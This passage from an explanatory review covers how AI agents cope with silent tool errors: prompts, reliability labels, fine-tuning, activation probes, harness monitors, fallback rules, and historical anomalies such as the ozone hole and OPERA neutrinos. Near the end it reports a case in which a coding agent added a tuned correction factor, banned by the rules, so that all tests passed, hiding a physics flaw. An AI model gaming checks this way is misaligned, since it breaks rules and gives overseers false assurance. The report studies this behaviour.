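The 2023 version of PoseBusters had a similar loophole. It set a minimum distance between ligand and protein but no maximum, so a well-shaped ligand floating 30 Å from the protein would pass. Later versions added a maximum. Rules that forbid certain results need to be paired with rules that require something to happen, such as the turbine turning, the ligand touching the protein, or the stored mass rising.

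Some predictors now optimise directly for physical validity. In *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps*, Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues (2026) guide a structure generator with a reward that penalises clashes and distorted bonds. This produces more usable structures, but it also makes passing a clash test weaker evidence that the pose is right.

An invented example shows how much less. Suppose 60% of a model's poses are right, and 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones pass the checker. A pose that passes is then right with probability

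0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80) ≈ 64%,

so the pass adds 4 points. If guidance raises the pass rates to 99% and 98%, the probability is about 60%, and the pass adds almost nothing. The checker is still worth running, since a clash would be a fault in any pose, but it no longer helps to pick the right one.

A developer can keep some of a checker's value by withholding a few tests from the optimiser and measuring how often known wrong results pass. If nearly all of them pass, the agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as a second predictor or a measurement.

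## Making an agent act on a suspect result

A validity checker can flag an impossible logS of +3, but the flag is useful only if it changes the answer that reaches the user. Developers have tried rewording the agent's instructions, labelling tool results, retraining the model and letting the surrounding software decide what to do with a suspect result. All of these can also make the answer worse when the tool was right.

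### Instructions to be careful

Sun and colleagues (2024) tried three additions to the prompt in their broken-calculator test. The first was a disclaimer that the tool can give incorrect answers, with a request to verify the output. The second combined the disclaimer with a confidence score for the calculator's answer. The third was a checklist of four questions about the answer's sign, its magnitude, its last digit and all its digits.

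When the five models reasoned step by step, they averaged 63% correct answers without a warning, 78% with either the disclaimer or the confidence score, and 77% with the checklist. The score and the checklist did no better than the one-sentence disclaimer, even though the researchers used their knowledge of the errors to create both. They computed the score from the distance between the wrong answer and the true one, which a real calculator could not do, and they wrote the checklist around the errors they had injected.

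The gains were much smaller on naturally occurring mistakes. Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to accept or reject moves proposed by the action planner of a simulated household robot. Without a warning, GPT-4o scored 57 out of 100 and Gemini 1.5 scored 64. The best of the three prompts raised these scores by 3 points and 1 point, respectively.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested newer prompts on six of its models. COMPARE required the agent to compare the tool result with its prior knowledge and the constraints of the task, and to base its answer on that comparison. VERIFY required one follow-up check of a different kind, such as a reworded search or another way of calculating, but only if the result conflicted with what the agent knew. DISCLOSE required the agent to state the competing claims and the basis for each. The table gives averages in per cent.

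| Measure | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy with correct results | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search: adoption of wrong results | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries: accuracy with correct results | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Summaries: adoption of wrong results | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code: accuracy with correct results | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
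| Code: adoption of wrong results | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

The search figures slightly overstate COMPARE's benefit, because the instructions changed how often agents searched and therefore which runs count towards adoption. On questions where the wrong answer reached the agent both with and without the instruction, COMPARE lowered adoption by 5.3 points and VERIFY by 4.0.

COMPARE's loss of accuracy in search came almost entirely from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five averaged 95% with and without the instruction. The planted wrong answer also appeared in only 204 of Qwen3-30B's 418 runs, down from about 378, which suggests that the model had started to answer from memory instead of searching. Without search, it gets 42% of these questions right. If it searched on 54% of the questions and answered the rest from memory, it would score about 0.54 × 90.7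 + 0.46 × 42.3 ≈ 68%, close to the measured 71.5%.

With summaries, COMPARE lost the most accuracy on famous novels. Agents adopted false claims about these books less often (11.4%, down from 33.0%), but their accuracy with correct summaries fell from 60.0% to 49.5%. They probably rewrote the summaries from their own memory of the books, which kept out the planted claim and often the correct one too.

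VERIFY makes the agent check a result with a tool rather than from memory. If the tool was right, a second search finds the same answer, so an unnecessary check adds a call but doesn't reduce accuracy. If every page is wrong, the second search is misleading too, which is why adoption in search stayed at 70%.

The break-even rule from the tests of tool-memory conflicts also applies here. In search, COMPARE lowered accuracy on correct results by 3.3 points and prevented at most 5.3 points of wrong answers, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than 3.3 / (3.3 + 5.3) ≈ 38% of results are wrong. Any loss of accuracy from VERIFY was too small to measure. DISCLOSE is meant to produce warnings, so adoption is a harsh test of it, but it had one bad side effect, raising Muse Glimmer's adoption of false summaries from 49.9% to 61.5%.

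### Labels on tool results

A company that sells a search tool could attach a reliability label to each result. The researchers added labels to the altered search results and told the models to consider them. Some labels named a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X), while others rated reliability as "high" or "low", or as a number from 0.10 to 0.95.

The label "low" reduced adoption by 4.0 points on the same questions, and "high" made no clear difference. The effect of the numbers could be due to chance. Models adopted wrong answers labelled Reuters and Reddit almost equally often (72.2% and 72.0%). Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a reliable effect.

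The design of the test may explain part of this. Every result in a search carried the same label and supported the same wrong answer, so an agent that took "low" seriously had no better result to use. Labels could help more when a search returns both good and bad sources. The researchers labelled only wrong results, so the test couldn't show whether mistakenly labelling a correct result "low" does harm.

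### Training and steering the model

The researchers also trained three open models further, using four recipes. The first two used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example runs. One used 194 successful runs with correct search results, and the other added 64 runs in which a model had resisted a wrong one. The third, preference training, used 327 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same wrong result, and taught the model to prefer the reply that resisted it. The fourth, reinforcement learning, rewarded right answers whether or not the search results were correct. The table shows the changes in percentage points, first in accuracy when the results were correct, then in how often the model adopted wrong results.

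| Recipe | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating runs with correct results | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| The same, plus runs that resisted wrong results | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| Preference training | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and for two of them the change could be due to chance. Imitation made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. All the example runs came from a Qwen model, which may be why they worked less well for the other two. In a separate trial, the researchers trained Gemma-4-12B to match the output of a teacher model. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to 73.0% or less, and its adoption rate rose slightly. The training sets were small, so larger ones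 might work better.

The models may already hold information that their answers don't reflect. The researchers looked at the activations of three models, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads, just after the first code result arrived. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to tell wrong results from correct ones. They used only runs in which the agent went on to accept the result, so the agents behaved alike in both groups. The probe scored 0.997, 0.993 and 1.000 on the three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

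This fits the Qwen reasoning traces that contained the correct value just before a wrong answer. It is weaker evidence that the models doubted the number, because a probe can use any difference between correct and altered outputs. Multiplying an output by an arbitrary factor can flip its sign or add digits, and a probe could detect those changes even if they had no effect on the model's judgment.

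Steering tests whether the difference affects behaviour. The researchers added a multiple of the average difference between activations after wrong and after correct results to the model's activations while it wrote its answer. At a low strength, Qwen3-30B adopted the wrong result on 45% of 100 problems, down from 58%, and its accuracy with wrong results rose from 23% to 29%, with no loss of accuracy on correct results. At the highest strength, it adopted only 3% of wrong results, but its accuracy was only 2% with wrong results and 10% with correct ones. At the low strength, Gemma-4-31B adopted slightly fewer wrong results, 25% instead of 28%, but its accuracy with wrong results dropped from 17% to 7%.

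### Monitors that name another tool

Outcome Monitors, which Panthi and Abdelfattah published in August 2026, give the agent a next step when a result is suspect. Their software first reads correct runs from other tasks and keeps the rules that held in every run. A rule might be that a result repeats the identifier in the request, that a price is positive, that a status comes from a small set of words, or that one number is a fixed multiple of another plus a constant.

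When a new result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a short notice called a receipt. The receipt names the broken rule and lists the available tools that could do the same step. The agent can ignore it.

On 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with silent errors, four models completed 10.9% without the monitor and 28.1% with it, even though the ordinary instructions already told them to inspect unexpected outputs. In 62 cases a model succeeded only with the monitor, and in 7 only without it. After a receipt, agents switched to one of the listed tools 48.6% of the time, called some other tool 33.5%, and repeated the same call 14.0%.

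The list of tools produced the gain. When the researchers removed it and kept the rest of the receipt, completion fell back to the level without a monitor, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. A general caution with the list did about as well as an exact description of the broken rule, though the test could have missed a difference of less than about 18 points. In many of these tasks, the agents evidently needed a next step more than an explanation of what had gone wrong.

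The monitor adds about 7% to the cost of a run. In the same comparison, it raised completion by 15 points, while a second language model that reviewed every call before it ran raised completion by 3.75 points and added 498% to the cost. On tasks without a fault, agents completed 74 of 114 both with and without the monitor, though five runs succeeded only with it and five only without it.

The benefit disappears when the fault doesn't block the task. In a test with simulated apps, the agents finished 25 of 32 tasks either way. The monitor also flagged only about 46% of the faults in a test where Panthi and Abdelfattah had an author who had not seen the types of rule write faults from a published catalogue of real incidents. For one of the two models, it caught 83% of the violations that a rule about values could express and 22% of those inside plausible text.

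### Withholding the value

Rules learned from past results can't catch a wrong number that looks ordinary. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) solved this for database counts by sending extra queries. Their November study tested 15 public research databases and found that 11 accept at least one plausible mistake in a request without reporting an error. When the researchers misnamed a filter in a request to ChEMBL, a collection of data on drug-like molecules, it returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

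Their program, SilentGuard, relies on the fact that records with a property and records without it must add up to the total. Suppose a catalogue has 250 samples that passed quality control, and the agent asks how many of those are tumour samples. For any two conditions A and B,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

If the database works, it might return 90 tumour samples and 160 others, which add up to 250. If it ignores the tumour filter, it returns 250 for both queries, which add up to 500 instead of 250. The program can detect this error without knowing the true count.

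SilentGuard runs in the harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. If a count fails the check, the harness tries once more. If it fails again, the harness removes the number and tells the agent to ask in a different way or to say that it cannot determine the count. From then on, the harness accepts only a count that has passed a check. After rejecting two that have not, it answers "cannot be determined" itself.

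Dip and colleagues tested this with seven open models on 36 counting tasks, using faults that recurred on every call. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Method | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct when there is no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Every call sent twice | 74.4 | 17.3 | 8.3 | 88.3 |
| Checklist in the prompt | 72.3 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 84.1 |
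| Outcome Monitors | 72.2 | 16.6 | 11.2 | 86.1 |
| Warning, with permission not to answer | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Value withheld | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

When a check warned agents about a suspect result but didn't tell them they could answer "cannot be determined", 70.1% of their answers were wrong. The agents had noticed the warning, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after an earlier version of it and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. They still gave the suspect number, perhaps because the task asked for a number. When a warning from the same check came with permission to answer "cannot be determined", errors fell to 18.2%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With the same permission and a general caution but no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

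Stronger models have the same weakness. Without a safeguard, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs. A warning cut this to 11.3%, but Sol's accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. When Sol had to run the check itself, its wrong answers fell to 2.5%, but it solved only 29.2% of fault-free tasks. When the value was withheld, Sol gave no wrong answers in faulty runs and solved every fault-free task.

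The harness can be this strict because a correct count can't fail the check if the database applies its filters properly. A rule learned from examples is less certain. SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a rule that held on *n* correct results as 1/(*n* + 2), and withholds a value only if the estimate is 1% or lower. A rule based on 20 examples has an estimated rate of 4.5%, so it produces a warning. It would need 98 examples before it could withhold a value.

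Some faults pass the check. For example, a server that counts "batch_10" under "batch_1" in every query gives wrong answers that still add up. On six fault types that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%.

The drop from 74.0% to 1.7% also comes almost entirely from agents giving no answer. The results were different on nine real databases, where the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. The harness rejected the misnamed filter and returned a list of the valid ones, so the agent could usually correct its request. When the researchers instead gave the wrong date format for a valid filter, the harness had no such list to return, and agents declined to answer in 77.1% of runs and were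 right in 2.9%.

### Checking results before a workflow releases them

*Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) applied the same idea to whole analyses in October. One workflow summarised a published comparison of gene-analysis software, and the other simulated an epidemic. In each workflow, a shared first step led to two branches, each ending in a result. The harness decided which results to release. Across 60 test cases, injected faults affected 55 of the 120 results.

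| How the harness decided | Valid results delivered | Invalid results released | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every check, stop everything at the first failure | 48 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Run every check, stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Fixed rules that repair failures | 83 | 37 | 11.1 |
| Validate when a risk model advises it, then repair | 100 | 0 | 19.7 |
| Validate every candidate, then repair | 112 | 0 | 25.2 |

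The fixed rules included some mandatory checks and were supposed to add more validators whenever a result came close to failing. No result did, because the faulty ones passed the mandatory checks comfortably. The harness therefore repaired the obvious failures but released 37 wrong results. Validating everything caught all 37, at more than twice the cost.

The risk model, a simple statistical formula, used 31% fewer validators and delivered 12 fewer valid results. When Acharya and colleagues placed about the same number of validators at random, 101 results were valid and 3 invalid ones got through. The difference from the risk model's results is too small to show that the model chose well where to put validators. The same team designed both the faults and the validators, so the zeros show that validators work on the faults they were written for.

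Adding a language model brought no measurable benefit. When the models chose repairs from a fixed menu, two of the three left every outcome unchanged, and Gemma 3 27B delivered 16 fewer valid results when combined with the risk model. When they reviewed results before release, the three models together approved all 846 they saw, including 132 that were invalid. But the harness consulted them only when no check had failed, and their instructions then were to approve. The study therefore can't show whether a model with more freedom would have caught the invalid results.

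### Why a rejection needs a fallback

Validating everything produced 112 valid results out of 120 in Acharya and colleagues' benchmark, while withholding bad counts in the counting tasks left agents with almost no correct ones. The benchmarks differ in whether a rejected result could be corrected. Acharya and colleagues ensured that every fault had an approved repair, such as rebuilding a table from its verified source. In the counting tasks, the server returned the same wrong number however often the agent asked, and no other tool had the records.

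Acharya and colleagues treat a wrong result as six times as bad as a missing one. If a result is wrong with probability *p*, accepting it has an expected penalty of 6*p*, compared with 1 for giving no answer, so the agent should accept it only if *p* < 1/6. By the same calculation, the agent should use a fallback only if the probability that it is right is above 5/6, or about 83%.

If a predictor returns an impossible +3, then *p* = 1. A fallback that is right 60% of the time has an expected loss of 2.4, compared with 6 for keeping the +3 and 1 for reporting no value, so reporting no value is best. In a rough screening where a wrong value is only twice as bad as a missing one, the threshold falls to 50%, so the same fallback is worth using.

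By the same calculation, an agent shouldn't act on every doubt. At Kraishan's rates, a result the agent has flagged is still only about 4% likely to be wrong, far below 1/6.

A fallback must also be right in the cases where the tool is wrong, and its average accuracy may be a poor measure of how well it does on them. For example, a second solubility predictor trained on the same uncharged compounds will probably fail on the same salts.

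### What to do after a failed check

The evidence supports trying the options in an order that starts with the ones that can still produce a full answer.

1. **Rerun.** The agent should look for a mistake in its own inputs, then repeat the call once. Repeating works on temporary faults. On ToolMaze errors that affected only one call, sending every call twice led to 60.4% completion, against 47.6% for SilentGuard. It does nothing against a lasting fault, and the same number a second time is no confirmation. The harness should limit reruns to calls that only read data, because the policy of sending every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run.

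2. **Use a different method.** This could be another predictor, an exact calculation or a measurement, and its result has to pass the same checks. The harness should offer the alternatives by name, as the receipts did. It should be slower to vouch for a repaired value. Dip and colleagues tried a version that recounted records by another route and marked the new count as verified. On their six new fault types, 49 of the repairs were wrong and carried that mark.

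3. **Narrow the claim.** One bad value rarely spoils a whole analysis. Stopping only the affected branch gave Acharya and colleagues 64 valid results instead of 48. An agent that has to rank ten compounds can rank nine and leave the tenth out, as long as it says so.

4. **Warn the user.** A warning suits a result that has failed only a soft limit and may well be correct. The harness should attach it to the final answer itself, because agents that pass on a wrong result rarely warn the user themselves.

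5. **Stop.** If a hard limit has failed and no alternative passes, the agent should report that it could not determine the value and name the check that failed. The prompt has to permit this answer.

For the compound with a predicted logS of +3, the harness withholds the number and the agent calls the predictor again. If the result is still +3 and the structure it sent was correct, the agent calls a second predictor. That one returns −3.8, below the ceiling of 0.64, so the agent reports −3.8 and mentions that the first predictor failed. If there is no second predictor, the agent leaves the compound out of the ranking and lists its solubility as undetermined.

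A value of +0.5 is physically possible, so the harness passes it to the agent. If the second predictor also gives a value near +0.5, the agent can report +0.5 and note that few compounds dissolve so well. If the second predictor gives −3, the agent should report both estimates unless it knows which predictor is more accurate for this type of compound.

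## Telling a discovery from a tool error

An agent that rejects every strange result will eventually reject a true one. Soft limits flag some correct values by design, and a few of those may be a project's most important results. But most strange results are errors, so the agent needs to know how much evidence to require before accepting one.

### The odds for one strange reading

Suppose an agent collects 10,000 results from a tool. Faults affect 1 result in 100, and 30% of faults produce a particular out-of-range reading. A real effect that always produces that reading occurs once in 10,000 cases. The agent can then expect 30 such readings from faults and one from a real effect, so each one has a 1/31 chance of being real, or about 3%.

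The agent now tries a method that works differently. Suppose this method agrees with the strange reading 90% of the time if the effect is real, and 1% of the time if the first reading was an error. Of the 31 readings, 1 real and 30 false, it will confirm on average 0.9 real ones and 0.3 false ones. If the two methods agree, the odds that the effect is real are therefore 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

In general,

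odds after a test = odds before it × P(test result if the effect is real) / P(test result if the reading is an error).

The fraction, called the Bayes factor, is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 here, and 90/30 = 3. The table applies the formula to other follow-up tests, with invented rates.

| Follow-up | Agrees if the effect is real | Agrees if the first reading was an error | Chance of a real effect after agreement |
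|---|---|---|---|
| Same deterministic tool, same input | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Second predictor trained on much the same data | 90% | 30% | 9% |
| Independent method | 90% | 1% | 75% |
| Two methods, independent of the tool and of each other | 81% | 0.01% | 99.6% |

Rerunning a deterministic program has a Bayes factor of 1 and changes nothing, because the output is the same whichever explanation is true.

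The starting odds matter as much as the check. If one compound in 100 really had the unusual value, the odds would favour a real effect by more than 3 to 1 before any check. If the reading broke a well-tested law and the chance of a real exception was one in a billion, the odds would favour error by 3 million to 1. After a confirmation with a Bayes factor of 90, they would still favour error by about 33,000 to 1.

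A limit that follows from a definition should rule a result out completely, but some limits depend on a hidden assumption. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Dan Shechtman, who saw a crystal pattern with five-fold symmetry in 1982. A theorem rules out that symmetry in periodic crystals, whose structure repeats at regular intervals. The theorem was correct, but Shechtman's crystal was not periodic. He won a Nobel Prize for the finding 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the consensus of the time would probably have discarded the pattern.

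### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

Textbooks often use the Antarctic ozone hole as a warning about automatic filters. In the usual version, NASA's software threw away the low readings from its Nimbus-7 satellite, and NASA found the hole only after British scientists published ground measurements in May 1985.

*Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) printed a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team, in which he said that NASA's software flagged ozone readings below 180 Dobson units as possible errors but kept them. (A Dobson unit measures the total ozone overhead, and 180 units would form a layer 1.8 mm thick at ground-level pressure.) Nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983.

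Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain why the software handled such values poorly. It calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so the hole was outside the range where the tool was valid. Many discoveries will fall outside a tool's valid range, because developers calibrate tools on what people have already seen.

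The team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984 and noticed a sudden jump in flags. They suspected the instrument, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. Readings from the rest of the world looked normal, as Gavin Schmidt (2017) notes in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, and a failing sensor would probably have affected those too.

The team then compared the satellite readings with those from the South Pole, the only Antarctic ground station whose data they had. The station's readings were about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. The ground data were wrong because the observers had used the wrong wavelengths. Correct ground readings from October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and the team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

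Most of this account comes from NASA scientists explaining their own delay. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, was more critical. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment under Schmidt's article, he said that NASA had flagged about 70% of that October's data and that nobody was looking, though he also said that NASA hadn't deleted the data. The abstract supports NASA's claim that its team was studying the low values before the British paper came out.

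In the odds calculation, an independent method that disagrees with the first reading moves the odds against a real effect from 30 to 1 to about 300 to 1. That shift is too large if the second method is itself faulty. The satellite team trusted the South Pole station as a reference and lost several months because of the station's error.

The British station at Halley Bay had better evidence but did not send its data to the world archive. In October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British authors, wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units. That centre did not manage the satellite instruments, and NASA had not yet processed that month's data. Schmidt therefore blames poor communication more than the software.

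### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, the OPERA experiment at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, had travelled faster than light. They had come 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, and seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) gives the excess speed as 20 parts per million, based on more than 15,000 neutrinos.

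OPERA's result was very unlikely to be a real discovery, even before anyone checked the equipment. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, cite neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987, which travelled at the speed of light to within 2 parts in a billion. Those neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's, so they did not strictly rule out the new result.

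The large sample could not rule out a timing error, because averaging over 15,000 neutrinos reduces random errors but not a delay that shifts every measurement by about the same amount.

In November 2011, the team repeated the measurement with 3-nanosecond pulses instead of the original 10.5-microsecond ones and got the same answer from about 20 neutrinos. This ruled out mistakes in matching neutrinos to the long pulses, but the signals still went through the same optical fibre and master clock. CERN overstated the result when it said the test "confirms the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement", although it also called for independent measurements.

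The fault was a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Less light reached the clock's electronics, so the timing signal registered about 73 nanoseconds late, which made the neutrinos appear early. The team had measured the delay correctly in 2006 and 2007, before the connection went wrong. They also found that the clock's oscillator ran 0.124 parts per million fast, which had the opposite effect. After correcting both errors, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 11 nanoseconds, which is consistent with travel at the speed of light.

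ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, used its own timing system to measure seven neutrinos, and all of their speeds were consistent with the speed of light. Because this timing did not depend on OPERA's cable, those seven were better evidence of how fast neutrinos travel than OPERA's 15,000.

The other check used muons, which are particles produced by cosmic rays, instead of the neutrino beam. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, looked at 306 muons that had crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector about 160 metres away. The time between the two detections should have stayed constant over the years, but it shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, when the team repaired the connection. The test didn't depend on the distance to CERN or the speed of neutrinos, so it measured the fault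 alone.

### Whether A-Lab's materials were new

OPERA's researchers doubted their own result and asked others to check it, but the software in A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, had no comparable step for questioning results. A-Lab's robots mix and heat powders, and its software analyzes the product's X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

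In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined these compounds and two more that were made with human help. They concluded that none had been new when the A-Lab paper came out, because most were misidentified and the few that A-Lab had identified correctly were already known.

The target compounds came from a database of calculated structures, all of them ordered, meaning that each element has its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same positions at random, which is called disorder. An ordered version of a known disordered compound therefore looked new. Leeman and colleagues think this explains about two thirds of the claimed successes.

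It can be hard to tell a new compound from a known, disordered version of it by X-ray diffraction, particularly when the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Suppose the pattern fits the target 95% of the time when the new compound is present and 60% of the time when the powder is the known version. The Bayes factor is then only about 1.6, so a good fit is almost no evidence of a discovery. Leeman and colleagues argue that such a test must first try to explain the pattern with known materials.

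In an *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues said they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The paper's title no longer calls the materials novel. They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

The correction largely settles the novelty question in the critics' favour, but the two groups still disagree about what A-Lab made. An agent that reports a new material claims both that the material is there and that nobody has made it before, and each claim needs its own test.

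### Agents that received false findings

People needed months or years to resolve these cases. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested how agents react to a false finding in the middle of a research project, using simulated projects based on 30 neuroscience papers. In each project, the agent proposes a topic and designs a study, and the software returns a result from the paper. The agent then repeats the study, explores another topic or draws a conclusion.

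In some runs, the software randomly replaced true results with plausible false ones. Cui counted the agent as having spotted a false result if it asked for the study again as its next move. The models included o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2025 and older than those now in use.

When Cui showed models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many models were right only about half the time. During a project, agents sometimes spotted an even smaller share. Cui's explanation is that agents on a long project are busy planning and keeping their story coherent, so they pay less attention to whether the latest result is believable. Agents did ask for more repeats as false results became more common.

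The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model that answers "valid" or "invalid" by tossing a coin rejects half of the true results as well as half of the false ones. Cui's agents rarely repeated a study after a true result. Suppose an agent repeats the study after 40% of false results and 2% of true ones. Its decision to repeat then multiplies the odds that the result is false by 20, whereas an "invalid" from the coin toss leaves those odds unchanged. The agents' doubts could therefore have been quite informative, even though they doubted too seldom.

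The model's task also differs between the two settings. In the isolated test, the model only has to judge a statement, but in a project it has to decide, without being asked, that the result is worth trying to reproduce. Either the extra context or this difference in task could explain the drop.

Most of the models also did worse on papers published after their training data ended. This matters for discovery, because nobody has published the answer to a truly new question.

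### A discrepancy that the agent tuned away

An agent can also make a discrepancy disappear without explaining it. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a project in which a physicist supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over 57 sessions and 12 working days. The agent wrote about 2,100 lines of code to predict how galaxies cluster, and the code's output was compared with that of an established program, CLASS-PT.

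Nguyen documented 15 issues. The agent solved ten, including a wrong unit factor and incomplete tables, by comparing its numbers with reference data. Nguyen sped up two more by noticing that a value was the wrong size, and the other three needed a physicist.

One of those three took up most of the project. The agent had chosen a code design that assumed a smoothing effect was the same in every direction. In astronomers' maps, the effect is stronger along the line of sight because the galaxies are moving. For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients, and every fix that improved one output made another worse. Errors stayed between 8% and 86%.

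Nguyen asked the agent to reconsider whether its design could represent the physics at all. The agent defended the design and went back to adjusting coefficients. It changed course only when Nguyen told it that the smoothing depended on direction. It then rewrote the code in a single session, and the errors fell to 1% or 2%.

The other two issues concerned one patch. Two of the nine outputs still differed from the reference by 1% to 2%, so the agent added a correction factor, α, and searched for the value that worked best. At α = 0.27, all nine outputs came within 1% of the reference, and every test passed. The written rules banned fudge factors, but the agent treated α as an ordinary free parameter.

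Nguyen asked what α stood for. It corresponded to nothing in the theory and did not appear in CLASS-PT. Setting α to 0 raised previously small errors above 1%, a sign that the factor was hiding a flaw in the code. The remaining error arose because the agent had left the same directional effect out of one part of the calculation. Adding it took three lines of code and no tuned numbers.

The small discrepancy was therefore evidence of a real physical effect missing from the code, and the agent removed the discrepancy by fitting a number. The same could happen to an anomaly in new data. If an agent chooses a correction because it makes a strange result fit, the fit is little evidence that the correction is right.

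The study covered one project with one physicist, who also decided which issues had needed help. Nguyen counts 13 to 15 issues, depending on how one counts the patch. Because the physicist stepped in only when the agent was stuck, the study can't show how often such advice would have been wrong.

### Weighing one result after another

Deciding whether an anomaly is real usually takes several pieces of evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests how models update their beliefs as evidence arrives. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 episodes built from published data on drugs, gene editing and human genetics. Each episode states a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the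 probability that the hypothesis is true.

Igoe and colleagues score the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses are true, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that.

The models did have useful knowledge about which hypotheses were true. On a measure of whether true hypotheses got higher probabilities than false ones, Opus 5 scored 0.752 and Sol 0.737, where 0.5 is chance. But their probabilities were too low overall. In most real searches, fewer than half of the hypotheses are true, so some of this pessimism may be sensible outside the benchmark. Telling the models that half of the hypotheses were true made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made them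 worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones.

The researchers also measured how much each new result changed a model's odds. They express the change in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor, so that successive pieces of evidence can be added together. In the example at the start of this section, the odds begin at −14.8 decibans and the independent method adds 19.5, giving 4.8 (from the unrounded values), or 3 to 1 in favour.

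On average, models updated in the right direction, up after supporting results and down after contrary ones, but they updated too far. The slope used to measure this is 1 when updates are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. The slope was 0.13 for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first, so its updates were about eight times too big. The slopes for Opus 5 and Sol were higher but still below 1.

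An agent with a slope of 0.5 would double the weight of every result. For the anomaly, it would count the independent method's agreement as 39 decibans instead of 19.5 and conclude that the effect was 99.6% likely, when the right figure is 75%.

Some models also gave more weight to evidence that came early, so the order in which an agent reads its tool results could affect its conclusion. On the drug data, Opus 5 preferred broad summaries to specific measurements.

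Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities, and the training helped. The version with the best overall forecasts reached a Brier score of 0.177. A different version's updates were closest to the right size, with a slope of 0.89.

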